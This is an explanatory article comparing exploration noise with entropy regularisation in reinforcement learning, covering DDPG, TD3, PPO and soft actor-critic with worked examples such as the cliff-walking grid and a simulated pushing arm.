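# Exploration noise and entropy regularisation in reinforcement learning, and how each shapes behaviour in unseen states

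## How an agent learns, explores and meets new states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. The agent is not told which actions are correct, so it has to try them, including some that look poor at the time, to find out where they lead. One common way to make it explore is to add random noise to the actions it would otherwise take. Another is to give it extra reward for keeping its choices random. The two methods can produce training data that covers different situations, and they may also lead the agent to behave differently in situations it never met in training.

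Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained simulated robot arms to push a puck across a table to a goal with no obstacles in the way. They then put a barrier on the table and ran the trained arms again. An arm's behaviour at the barrier depends on what it learned during the obstacle-free training.

### The pushing task in standard terms

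Gymnasium's *Pusher*, a widely used simulation of the task, has an arm with shoulder, elbow, forearm and wrist joints. At each step the agent chooses an action, here seven torques, each between −2 and 2. It bases this choice on the state, a description of the situation complete enough to determine what can happen next. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, a documentation page for software that runs such simulations in bulk, lists the 23 numbers in the agent's input: seven joint positions, seven joint velocities, and three coordinates each for the fingertip, the puck and the goal. One attempt, or episode, lasts at most 100 steps.

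After each action the environment returns a reward, a single number. For a pushing arm it might be higher the closer the puck is to the goal. The agent's aim is a large total over the whole episode, so a step that earns little now can still be a good one. That total is the return, and it usually includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

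Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. This gives the agent a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count.

The policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, π(a|s), and the agent samples from those probabilities. Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Q is more practical for choosing actions, because the agent can compare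 the Q-values of the available actions and take the action with the highest.

Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three cells. Moving down out of the bottom cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while leaving at the top ends it with no reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and optimal play, moving down is worth 1 in the bottom cell, 0.9 in the middle cell and 0.81 in the top cell.

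### Why the agent has to explore

An agent that starts with a table of zeros has to learn those numbers. In the run that Murphy traces, the agent learns the value 1 for the bottom cell in its first episode, 0.9 for the middle cell in the second and 0.81 for the top cell in the third. The reward's influence spreads backwards one cell at a time, and only through moves the agent has made. Moving *up* from the bottom cell is also worth 0.81, since the agent can turn round and come back, but the table shows 0 for that move until the agent first tries it in the third episode.

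The mistake was harmless in this corridor because moving down was better anyway. But if the untried action is the best one, an agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate may never find out. This is the exploration–exploitation trade-off. The agent earns reward by acting on its current estimates, but it can correct a wrong estimate only by sometimes acting against it.

When there are too many states to list, as there are for the arm, researchers replace the table with a neural network that computes Q-values or actions from the state. The network produces an output for every possible input, and training it on some states changes its outputs for others, whereas an untried action in a table keeps its starting value.

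The states in the training data matter a good deal, and in reinforcement learning the agent's own behaviour largely determines them. An image classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures, whereas an agent's data change as its policy changes. An arm that always pushes the puck round to the left gathers data about the left side of the table and almost none about the right. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which an agent that solves its training tasks and stops exploring ends up training only on the states along its best routes. One of the paper's test environments is Four Rooms, a grid of rooms connected by doorways, with a goal cell in one of them. The new data there would shrink to the cells between start and goal and no longer include the far corners of the rooms.

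### On-policy and off-policy learning

How much this narrowing hurts depends partly on whether the algorithm can still use old data. On-policy algorithms learn about the policy that is collecting the data, including its exploratory moves, whereas off-policy algorithms can learn about one policy from data that another policy collected.

Two classic methods, SARSA and Q-learning, differ in a single term. Both take a step from state s by action a, receive reward r and arrive in a new state s′. Both then nudge Q(s, a) towards a target:

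- SARSA (on-policy): r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.
- Q-learning (off-policy): r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over all the actions available in s′.

Suppose the puck's shortest route runs along the edge of the table, and the arm's exploratory jolts sometimes knock the puck off. SARSA learns lower values for states near the edge, because they are worse under a policy that includes the jolts. Q-learning estimates the value those states would have if the agent acted greedily from then on, without jolts, so it can still rate the edge route highly. Whether exploration noise affects the learned values therefore depends on the algorithm.

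Off-policy algorithms usually store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random batches drawn from it. Each transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. According to Murphy, this helps because the agent can learn from each transition many times and because batches no longer consist of nearly identical consecutive transitions. The buffer also mixes transitions from many earlier versions of the policy, so a clumsy push from early in training can keep influencing the network long after the agent has stopped making such pushes, at least until newer data displace it.

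Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an off-policy algorithm that trains a policy to be random as well as successful. It is the most widely used algorithm of this kind for tasks with continuous actions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another very common algorithm, is on-policy.

When a method approximates its values, builds its targets from its own estimates and learns off-policy all at once, the estimates can diverge. Murphy shows this with a seven-state problem in which every reward, and therefore every true value, is zero. The learned parameters still grow without limit when the data come from a policy unlike the one being evaluated.

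### Measuring randomness: entropy

To compare ways of exploring, researchers need a measure of how random a policy is. The usual one is entropy. For a policy that chooses among a finite set of actions in state s, it is

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

with the sum running over the actions. Spinning Up's *Soft Actor-Critic*, a tutorial page, explains the idea with a coin: a fair coin has high entropy, and one weighted to come up heads nearly every time has low entropy. A policy with two actions behaves in the same way. Using logarithms to base 2, which give the answer in bits:

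- Probabilities 0.5 and 0.5: H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit.
- Probabilities 0.9 and 0.1: H ≈ 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.469 bits.

A policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which changes only the units and makes the two figures about 0.693 and 0.325.

For continuous actions such as torques, an integral replaces the sum, and entropy can be negative. A torque spread evenly over the range from −2 to 2 has an entropy of 2 bits. If it is spread evenly over an interval half a unit wide, its entropy is −1 bit, which is negative because the interval is narrower than one unit.

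This quantity is policy entropy, and it is defined separately for each state. A policy may be nearly random in the middle of the table and nearly deterministic beside the edge. Policy entropy differs from state entropy, which measures how widely the visited states are spread. An arm whose torques jitter back and forth can have high policy entropy while the puck hardly moves.

You also can't tell from a policy's entropy where its randomness came from. Suppose an agent with two actions takes its preferred one 80% of the time and otherwise picks between the two by a fair coin toss. Its action probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits. Another agent may have the same probabilities in that state, and so the same entropy, because its training rewarded entropy. The two may still differ in every other state, because the first agent tosses its coin equally often everywhere,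 while the second agent's training can make it more random in some states than in others.

### The policy that collects data and the policy in use

The behaviour policy, which includes any exploration noise, collects the training data. The deployed policy is the one used after training, often with the randomness switched off. In the two-action case, this changes the action probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 1 and 0. The agent then no longer takes the action it took in one step out of ten during training, or reaches the states that only this action led to.

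Experiments on exploration are easy to misread because an agent may cope well with something new either because it learned from varied data or simply because it still acts at random and sometimes succeeds by chance. In Eysenbach and Levine's barrier test, the policy trained with an entropy reward stayed stochastic while the standard one was deterministic, so both causes could have contributed.

### Visited, reachable and unreachable states

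A "new situation" can mean several things. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by whether and how an agent could reach them. Some states lie on the paths that the trained policy follows from its usual starting points. Others lie off those paths, but a different policy could reach them in the same environment. The rest are valid states that no policy could reach from the training environment's starting points.

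Their simplest illustration is a grid in which the agent must move right at every step, either straight or diagonally. From its fixed starting cell, the agent can never reach the upper left corner, although an agent placed there could still reach the goal. They also built a version of Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man in which the player fills in line segments by moving along them. The table lists examples from the game alongside the pushing arm.

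| Kind of state | In the training data? | Pushing arm | Amidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the trained policy's paths | Almost always | Puck partway along its usual route | A position from the agent's normal play |
| Reachable, but off those paths | Only if exploration led there | Puck knocked into a far corner | A position after 20 random moves |
| Unreachable | Never | Puck wedged against the new barrier | A game that starts with one segment already filled |

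Witty and colleagues call the states in the middle row "off-policy states", but point out that the agent may have visited them in training without anyone knowing. An unseen state is one that is absent from the training data. Every unreachable state is therefore unseen, but whether a reachable state is unseen depends on how the agent explored.

The term "reachable" is also broad. Weltevrede and colleagues count a state as reachable if some policy has any chance of encountering it during training, while Witty and colleagues require that chance to exceed a small threshold. Under the first definition, nearly every physically possible arrangement of arm and puck on the empty table would count, including many that no training run of realistic length would produce.

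The barrier is harder to classify than the table suggests, because none of the 23 standard inputs describes an obstacle. Suppose the arm pushes the puck into the barrier and everything stops moving. No policy could have reached that state without the barrier, but the policy's inputs (fingertip beside the puck, all joints still) could match those from an arm that paused mid-push during training. A deterministic policy would then keep producing the same useless torques until the episode ended. Witty and colleagues classify changes in how the environment responds to actions as transfer learning, separate from unreachable states, and Eysenbach and Levine likewise treat the barrier as a disturbance to the dynamics. An agent can fail at the barrier without receiving any unfamiliar input, and getting past it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle unfamiliar inputs.

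We need to know which states each kind of exploration puts into the training data, and what determines how the agent behaves in all other states.

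## Noise added to the agent's actions

A deterministic policy has no randomness of its own, so any variation in the agent's actions has to come from outside it. With action noise, the agent works out the action its policy prefers, adds a random number and carries out the sum:

a = μ(s) + ε

Here μ is the deterministic policy, usually a neural network, and ε is the noise. Researchers commonly draw a new ε at every step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ that they set by hand. For the pushing arm, ε would be seven small random torques, one for each joint. Training adjusts μ to maximise the reward the agent would earn by following it without noise, even though the agent always adds noise while collecting data.

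### How DDPG learns from noisy data

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm that works this way. It trains two networks: an actor, which computes μ(s), and a critic, which estimates Q(s, a). Training and use go as follows:

1. **Collecting data.** The agent takes the noisy action a = μ(s) + ε and stores the resulting transition in the replay buffer.
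2. **Updating the critic.** For a random batch from the buffer, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′)). The target uses slow-moving copies of both networks, which keeps it from jumping about.
3. **Updating the actor.** Training changes the actor's weights so as to raise Q(s, μ(s)). The critic supplies the slope of Q with respect to the action, and the chain rule converts that slope into changes to the weights.
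4. **Testing and deployment.** The agent carries out μ(s) with no noise.

Suppose the policy prefers a torque of 0.5 at one joint and the noise adds 0.3. The arm applies 0.8, and the critic learns the value of applying 0.8 and then following μ without noise. If 0.8 is better than 0.5, the critic's estimate slopes upwards between the two, and the actor shifts towards larger torques. Neither update has a term for the noise, but the noise matters a good deal to learning, because the critic would have no basis for estimating that slope if the actions in the data never varied.

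The critic can learn about μ from actions that μ did not choose, so a researcher can change the noise without changing steps 2 and 3. Lillicrap and colleagues consider this an advantage of off-policy algorithms.

### TD3 and target policy smoothing

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) modifies DDPG to produce twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3). It addresses the problem that critics overestimate the value of some actions, and the actor, which is trained to maximise the critic's estimate, then shifts towards those actions. TD3 therefore trains two critics and computes its target from the lower of their estimates. It also updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, so that the critics' errors can shrink between actor updates.

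The remaining change puts noise into the target itself:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, ã), Q₂(s′, ã)), where ã = μ(s′) + ε′

Target policy smoothing adds noise ε′ to the target policy's action. The critics' training targets use the resulting action, ã. This noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, clipped to ±0.5, and is separate from the exploration noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the paper's experiments. The agent never carries out ã, but the critics learn values for a slightly noisy policy, whatever noise the agent used to collect the data.

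Smoothing can change the values enough to reverse their ranking. Suppose the arm could push the puck into either of two positions. In position A, the next torque leads to a return of 10 if it lies within 0.1 of the policy's choice and 4 otherwise. In position B, any torque near the policy's choice leads to a return of 8. Under DDPG's target, A is worth 10 and B is worth 8. With smoothing, only about 38% of the sampled torques fall within 0.1 of the policy's choice, so A averages about 6.3 while B stays at 8. An action that leads to B then looks better than one that leads to A.

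Fujimoto and colleagues introduced smoothing mainly because a narrow peak like the one in A may be an error in the critic, which a deterministic actor would still learn to exploit. They also liken it to SARSA and suggest that it could produce safer behaviour in random environments where the agent can fail. Their experiments suggest that smoothing helps learning. Removing it from TD3 reduced average return by about 28% on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by 12% on the two-legged Walker2d, by 6% on HalfCheetah and by less than 1% on Ant. All of these scores come from the undisturbed training environments, so they don't test whether smoothing makes behaviour safer.

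TD3's exploration method is still in use. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used it in *FastTD3* to train agents to control humanoid robots in many parallel simulations, with noise scales of up to 0.4. One of the resulting policies went on to control a full-size robot. They suspect that running so many simulations at once makes up for TD3's weak exploration, because differences between the simulations add variety to the data.

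### Other places to put the noise

Agents with a short list of actions usually explore with epsilon-greedy. With probability ε the agent picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest Q-value. The two-action agent described earlier, which tossed a coin one time in five, was epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.2. *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning* (2020) classes epsilon-greedy, too, as noise in the action space.

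For continuous actions, the main choice is how one draw relates to the next. White Gaussian noise has no memory. On a physical system its pushes largely cancel: over 25 steps, the average of independent draws has only a fifth of the spread of a single draw. An arm with heavy joints may tremble without going anywhere new. Lillicrap and colleagues therefore used Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which physicists devised to describe a particle moving with friction:

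ε_t = (1 − k) ε_{t−1} + σ η_t

with η_t a fresh standard normal draw and one unit of time per step. At their setting of k = 0.15, each value keeps 85% of the previous one, so about half of a push is still there four steps later.

Coloured noise has a parameter, β, that controls how strongly each noise value depends on earlier ones. *Colored Noise in PPO* (Hollenstein, Martius and Piater, 2023) defines it as noise whose power falls with frequency f as 1/f^β. White noise has β = 0, pink noise β = 1 and red noise β = 2. As β rises, slow drifts make up more of the noise, so a robot driven by it changes direction less often.

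Noise can also be added to the network that computes the action. In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) add random numbers to the policy's weights at the start of an episode and keep them fixed until it ends. The agent therefore behaves slightly differently from the unperturbed policy, but consistently throughout the episode. For example, a robot arm might push everything a little too far to the left, whereas action noise would make it shake. The same amount of weight noise can change behaviour a lot or hardly at all, so the method compares the actions of the perturbed and unperturbed policies and adjusts the noise scale σ to keep the difference near a chosen size. With an off-policy algorithm, the perturbed copy collects the data used to train the unperturbed network.

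Generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE) falls between the two. It adds noise to the action, but computes that noise as a function of the state and redraws the function's parameters only occasionally.

| Method | What the noise changes | When the agent draws again | Same state twice in one episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | Replaces the whole action now and then | Every step | Usually the same action |
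| White Gaussian | The action | Every step, independently | A different action |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck, pink, red | The action | Every step, with memory of earlier draws | A different action |
| Parameter noise | The policy's weights | Each episode | The same action |
| gSDE | The action, through a function of the state | Each episode or every few steps | The same action until the next redraw |

### Does the noise leave a mark on the learned policy?

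The deployed policy carries out μ(s) alone, but the noise used in training can still affect what μ has learned. In tabular Q-learning, this effect eventually disappears. As long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the values converge to the same numbers whatever noise it used. DDPG and TD3 have no such guarantee. They train on limited data, and their networks trade off accuracy in some states against accuracy in others. The actor's update also averages over the states in the replay buffer. The noise helps to determine which states those are, and so where the actor improves.

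In *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022) compared Gaussian and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise on the Mountain Car task. A car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight out, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Applying force reduces the reward and reaching the top earns 100, so an agent can get stuck doing nothing, for a return of 0. Untrained agents that acted purely on Gaussian or Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise scored almost the same, at −30.2 and −30.4 respectively. But when the researchers trained DDPG, TD3 and soft actor-critic with each noise, the agents solved the task only with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise.

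The noise can also affect how an agent solves a task. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Plappert and colleagues found that DDPG agents trained with action noise or no noise soon settled into flipping onto their backs and wiggling forwards. Agents trained with parameter noise began the same way but then learned to do better. These policies were tested with the noise off, so the difference came from what the networks had learned. The Atari scores are harder to attribute to learning alone, because those policies were tested with their exploration noise still on.

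On many standard benchmarks, DDPG learned good policies with no noise at all, which Plappert and colleagues attributed to rewards that guide the agent at every step. Fujimoto and colleagues saw no benefit from Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise over white noise, but they tested on benchmarks of this kind, where the type of noise may matter less. More noise does not reliably improve results. Hollenstein and colleagues found that larger noise tended to widen state coverage, but that shrinking the noise during training usually produced better policies, and more consistent ones from run to run, than keeping it constant.

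All of these effects come through the data. Noise can also affect the policy through the value targets, and that effect can persist however much data the agent collects. The standard illustration is the cliff-walking grid in the Q-learning section of Sutton and Barto's textbook. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start in the bottom left corner, the goal in the bottom right corner and a cliff along the ten cells between them. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Q-learning and SARSA both explore epsilon-greedily with ε = 0.1.

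Q-learning learns the shortest route, which goes up one cell, right along the cliff edge and down to the goal. This takes 13 steps, for a return of −13. But an agent on the edge moves at random 10% of the time, and one random move in four points down, so it has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step beside the cliff. Over ten such cells, the chance of falling is roughly 22% per crossing, an expected loss of about 22 before counting the extra steps after a restart. The route along the top row takes 17 steps, only 4 more.

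Unlike Q-learning, SARSA accounts for exploratory moves in its values. The Q-learning agent therefore keeps walking along the cliff edge and falling off, while the SARSA agent learns to take a detour through the upper part of the grid. SARSA earns more per episode during training, although Q-learning has found the better route for an agent that makes no random moves.

Once training ends and the random moves stop, the edge route earns −13 and the top-row route −17, the reverse of their order during training. SARSA's agent still takes the top-row route, although the noise that made it the better choice is gone. Shrinking ε gradually during training avoids this, because both methods then converge to the edge route.

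DDPG resembles Q-learning here because its target leaves out the noise. TD3 is closer to SARSA because its target includes noise, although the agent never performs the noisy action used in the target. In the grid, Q-learning and SARSA both have enough experience at the cliff edge, but they assign different values to cells they have both visited.

### Why PPO needs the noise inside its policy

Adding noise from outside works in DDPG because the critic can learn from any action. On-policy algorithms such as PPO have no such freedom. PPO's policy is stochastic to begin with: for each state the network gives the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the agent samples its action from that. Training then raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. It keeps track of the change with a ratio,

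π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

and stops rewarding changes once the ratio leaves a narrow band, often 0.8 to 1.2. The calculation assumes that the action came from π_old.

Suppose the policy's torque has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a researcher adds separate noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The torques that the arm applies then have a standard deviation of about 0.32. A torque 0.3 above the mean is within one standard deviation of the mean for the applied torques, but three standard deviations away under the policy's own formula. If that torque does well and training moves the mean 0.05 towards it, the policy's formula gives a probability ratio of about 4, while the distribution that produced the torque gives about 1.15. PPO would clip the change as too large, even though the ratio from the actual distribution is within the clipping band.

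*SA-VLA* (Pan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mismatch in vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. These policies build up an action over several small steps, and a common way to make them explore is to add noise of a fixed size at each step. *SA-VLA* argues that because this noise is missing from PPO's ratio, training can adjust the mean action but not the amount of randomness, and learning may become unstable when rewards are rare. It instead uses a network output to set the size of the noise in each situation, which makes the noise part of the policy and of the ratio.

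In tests on simulated manipulation tasks with shifted cameras and starting positions, learned noise beat fixed noise with both frequent and rare rewards. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mismatch, because the learned noise also varied with the scene and the fixed noise did not. A combined version started with a floor of fixed noise that shrank during training until only the learned noise remained. This raised the success rate from 83.00% to 83.75%, too small a gain to mean much with two random seeds per setting.

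Parameter noise has the same problem. To use it with TRPO, an on-policy relative of PPO, Plappert and colleagues had to change the gradient to account for the random weights.

Coloured noise can largely avoid the problem. Hollenstein and colleagues' version for PPO keeps the policy's mean and standard deviation and changes only how the random draws are correlated over time. Each action on its own still follows the normal distribution that PPO assumes, but the sequence of actions departs from PPO's assumptions because a push to the left makes another push to the left more likely. Across 16 environments, mild correlation (β = 0.5) gave the best average performance. It was statistically indistinguishable from the best setting in 11 environments, compared with 8 for white noise and 7 for pink. Earlier work had found pink noise to be the best default for off-policy algorithms. Hollenstein and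 colleagues suggest that PPO tolerates less correlation because stronger correlation takes the agent further from the states that its policy would otherwise visit.

### What "outside the objective" means

DDPG's objective does not account for exploration noise. The critic's target assumes no noise after the recorded action, the actor maximises the value of its noise-free action, and neither update changes σ. A DDPG agent therefore has no incentive to avoid states where its own noise is dangerous, or to seek out states where acting randomly does no harm.

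Other algorithms have only some of these properties. TD3 adds noise to the target, but this noise is separate from the noise the agent explores with. Adaptive parameter noise changes σ during training, but only to keep its effect on the actions at a chosen size, regardless of reward. *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning* describes a variant, noisy networks, in which the gradients of the ordinary learning loss set the size of the noise on the weights.

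Where noise enters the network is a poor guide to whether it is ordinary exploration noise. *Directed Information* (2026), a study of communication channels, adds such noise to the last hidden layer of a DDPG agent's actor network. The agent's action is a probability distribution, and adding random numbers to the output could leave probabilities that no longer sum to 1.

PPO's training optimises the randomness of the agent's actions, but the basic algorithm doesn't reward randomness itself. Training can therefore reduce the spread of actions whenever a narrower spread earns more reward. Pan and colleagues report that learned noise often collapses in this way when unconstrained, leaving the robot repeating nearly the same movements, so they set a minimum noise level.

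## Entropy as part of the objective

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, unlike basic PPO, makes randomness part of the goal. At every step the agent receives its ordinary reward plus an amount proportional to its policy entropy in the current state. Training maximises the expected discounted total of both:

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t ( r_t + α H(π(·|s_t)) ) ]

The entropy coefficient α sets how much reward each unit of entropy is worth. Entropies from here on are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so with α = 0.2 an extra nat of entropy is worth 0.2 of reward. As α approaches 0, the objective approaches the ordinary one.

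The best policy under the maximum-entropy objective depends on the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on that policy as halving α, whereas it leaves the best policy under the ordinary objective unchanged. An α that suits one task can therefore be far too large for another with smaller rewards.

### Soft values and the policy that follows from them

The values have to include future entropy as well as future reward. Researchers call these soft values, and the equations that link them are the soft Bellman equations:

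Q(s, a) = r + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = E[Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s)]

The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy entropy H, so the second line is the average Q-value plus α H. Q(s, a) includes the entropy in every later state but not in s, where the action is already given.

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the policy that makes V(s) as large as possible. It is

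π*(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q/α) over all actions, or the integral for continuous actions. To see why, solve this formula for Q and substitute the result into V(s). For any policy π, this gives

V(s) = α log Z(s) − α KL(π ‖ π*).

The last term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. No other term on the right-hand side depends on π, so π* is the best choice and its soft value is α log Z(s).

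With two actions, only the difference between their Q-values matters. The table compares π* with the epsilon-greedy agent from earlier, which chooses between the two actions with equal probability one time in five.

| Difference in Q | Maximum-entropy policy | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1α | 0.525 and 0.475 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| 2.2α | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| 5α | 0.993 and 0.007 | 0.9 and 0.1 |

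A maximum-entropy agent acts almost at random where its choice makes little difference and almost deterministically where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. This depends on the Q-values being right. If the critic wrongly assigns one action a much higher value than the rest, the agent will nearly stop trying the others, even if that estimate is based on very little data.

The entropy term also changes which policy is optimal. When the agent can observe the full state, at least one deterministic policy achieves the highest possible return, and DDPG searches for such a policy regardless of its exploration noise. With α above 0, the optimal policy is stochastic and may also lead the agent to different states.

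### How SAC trains its policy

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, start from a method that alternates two steps: compute the soft values of the current policy, then move the policy as close as possible to exp(Q/α). They prove that with a finite set of actions this converges to the best maximum-entropy policy within whatever family of policies the researcher allows. SAC approximates the method with neural networks. It has five of them, as *SACn* (2025) lists: an actor, two critics and a slow-moving copy of each critic. Training repeats these steps:

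1. **Collecting data.** The agent samples an action from its policy, with no added noise, and stores the transition in the replay buffer.
2. **Updating the critics.** For each transition in a random batch, SAC samples a new action a′ from the current policy in state s′. Both critics then move towards the target r + γ [min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′)], where Q₁ and Q₂ are the slow-moving copies. Taking the lower estimate counters overestimation, as in TD3.
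3. **Updating the actor.** Training changes the actor's weights to raise the average of Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) over the states in the batch.
4. **Updating α.** If the policy's average entropy is below a chosen target, α rises. If it is above the target, α falls.

The actor usually outputs a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for each part of the action, and the agent computes

a = tanh(μ(s) + σ(s) ε),

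with ε a fresh standard normal draw. The tanh function squashes the result into the range from −1 to 1, which the program then rescales to the robot's limits, such as −2 to 2 for the pushing arm's torques. This looks much like DDPG's noisy action, but σ(s) is an output of the network. The gradient in step 3 passes through it, so training can widen the spread in some states and narrow it in others.

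A squashed Gaussian can only approximate exp(Q/α). Suppose the arm could push the puck past an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, but not straight ahead. The ideal policy would give both sides equal probability, but a moderately narrow Gaussian has only one peak, so the actor usually favours one side.

### Tuning the entropy coefficient

Choosing α by hand is difficult because the right value depends on the size of the rewards, which also changes as the agent improves. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore maximise return subject to a minimum average entropy, and adjust α to meet that constraint. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains α here as a Lagrange multiplier, in effect the penalty weight for violating the constraint.

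A common entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions, or −7 nats for the pushing arm. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, give the example of an action spread evenly over a fifth of the range from −1 to 1, which has an entropy of ln 0.4, or about −0.92 nats. By the same calculation, a target of −1 nat per dimension corresponds to an even spread over about 18% of the range.

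The entropy target applies to the average over states. Haarnoja and colleagues reject a fixed entropy for every state so that the policy can explore where the best action is unclear and stay nearly deterministic where it is obvious. But the same α applies in every state, so all the variation in entropy between states has to come from the Q-values.

Researchers also limit the tuning of α. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses SAC to steer an underwater robot along a pipeline, with a target entropy of −1.8 nats and a minimum α of 0.018. The minimum lets the entropy reward shrink during training without disappearing.

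### What SAC deploys

After training, the agent usually takes the mean action, tanh(μ(s)), instead of sampling. Haarnoja and colleagues tested SAC this way, and *OASIS* (2026), a paper on mobile robot navigation, also computes the action deterministically in evaluation. The deployed SAC policy is then as deterministic as a DDPG policy, so any difference between them must come from what the networks learned.

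One such difference arises because SAC's critics estimate returns for a policy that keeps acting randomly, much as SARSA's values on the cliff-walking grid include the effects of its exploratory moves. Training can therefore move the policy's mean to an action that was best for a stochastic policy, even though the deployed agent no longer acts randomly.

### The entropy bonus in A2C and PPO

Advantage actor-critic (A2C) and many versions of PPO, which are on-policy methods, also have an entropy term, but its effect is narrower. At each update, they add α times the policy entropy in the current batch of states to the actor's objective. Their returns and value estimates still contain only rewards. The bonus therefore makes the policy more random in the states it already visits, but does not reward the agent for reaching states where it can be random later.

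Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to a state with one available action and right to a state with two, and all three complete paths earn the same reward. With an entropy bonus, left and right have the same value, so the best policy chooses each half the time. Under the full objective, ignoring discounting, right is worth α ln 2 more because the agent can act randomly there. Since exp(ln 2) = 2, the agent goes right two times out of three, whatever the value of α. The two methods therefore visit the states at different rates, even with the same rewards and entropy coefficient.

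| Method | What sets the spread of actions | Do the values include later entropy? | Action in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | The researcher | No | μ(s) |
| TD3 | The researcher | No, though the targets contain separate noise | μ(s) |
| PPO with a bonus | Training, for reward and entropy in the batch's states | No | Often the mean action |
| SAC | Training, for reward and entropy from now on | Yes | Usually the mean action |

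The two objectives can still lead to similar policies. *Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the bonus a "greedier procedure", but proves that this procedure maximises a lower bound on the full objective if successive policies stay close. When Schulman and colleagues compared the two on six Atari games, the full objective did about as well as the bonus, or possibly slightly better.

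Higher entropy can also help for reasons unrelated to finding new states. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed et al., 2018) found that in some environments a more random policy smooths the objective, which connects separate local optima and allows larger training steps. So an agent that scores better with an entropy term has not necessarily explored more widely.

### When entropy leads to the wrong state

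Rewarding later entropy can also make the agent choose a worse outcome. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show this with a small problem in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state, and any other number takes it to a bad one. It then picks a second number from the same range. In the good state, the second number earns +1 if it lies between −0.1 and 0.1, a tenth of the range, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, every number earns −1.

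An agent that cares only about reward should go to the good state and collect +1. For a maximum-entropy agent, the soft value of each state is α log Z, with Z an integral over a range of length 2. Ignoring discounting:

- Good state: V = α ln(0.2 e^(1/α) + 1.8 e^(−20/α)) ≈ 1 + α ln 0.2 ≈ 1 − 1.61α
- Bad state: V = α ln(2 e^(−1/α)) = −1 + α ln 2 ≈ −1 + 0.69α

The term with −20 is negligible because the agent almost never picks those numbers. The two values are equal when 2 = α ln 10, or α ≈ 0.87. Above that, the bad state has the higher soft value. The agent gives up 2 in reward to go there, but gains 2.3 nats of entropy because it can pick any number.

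Zhang and colleagues used α = 1, which gives soft values of about −0.31 for the bad state and −0.61 for the good one. The exact maximum-entropy policy would then go to the bad state only 57% of the time. But in their experiment, the mean of SAC's Gaussian settled in the middle of the range of actions that lead to the bad state. An agent deployed with that mean action would go there every time, rather than 57% of the time. PPO learned to go to the good state.

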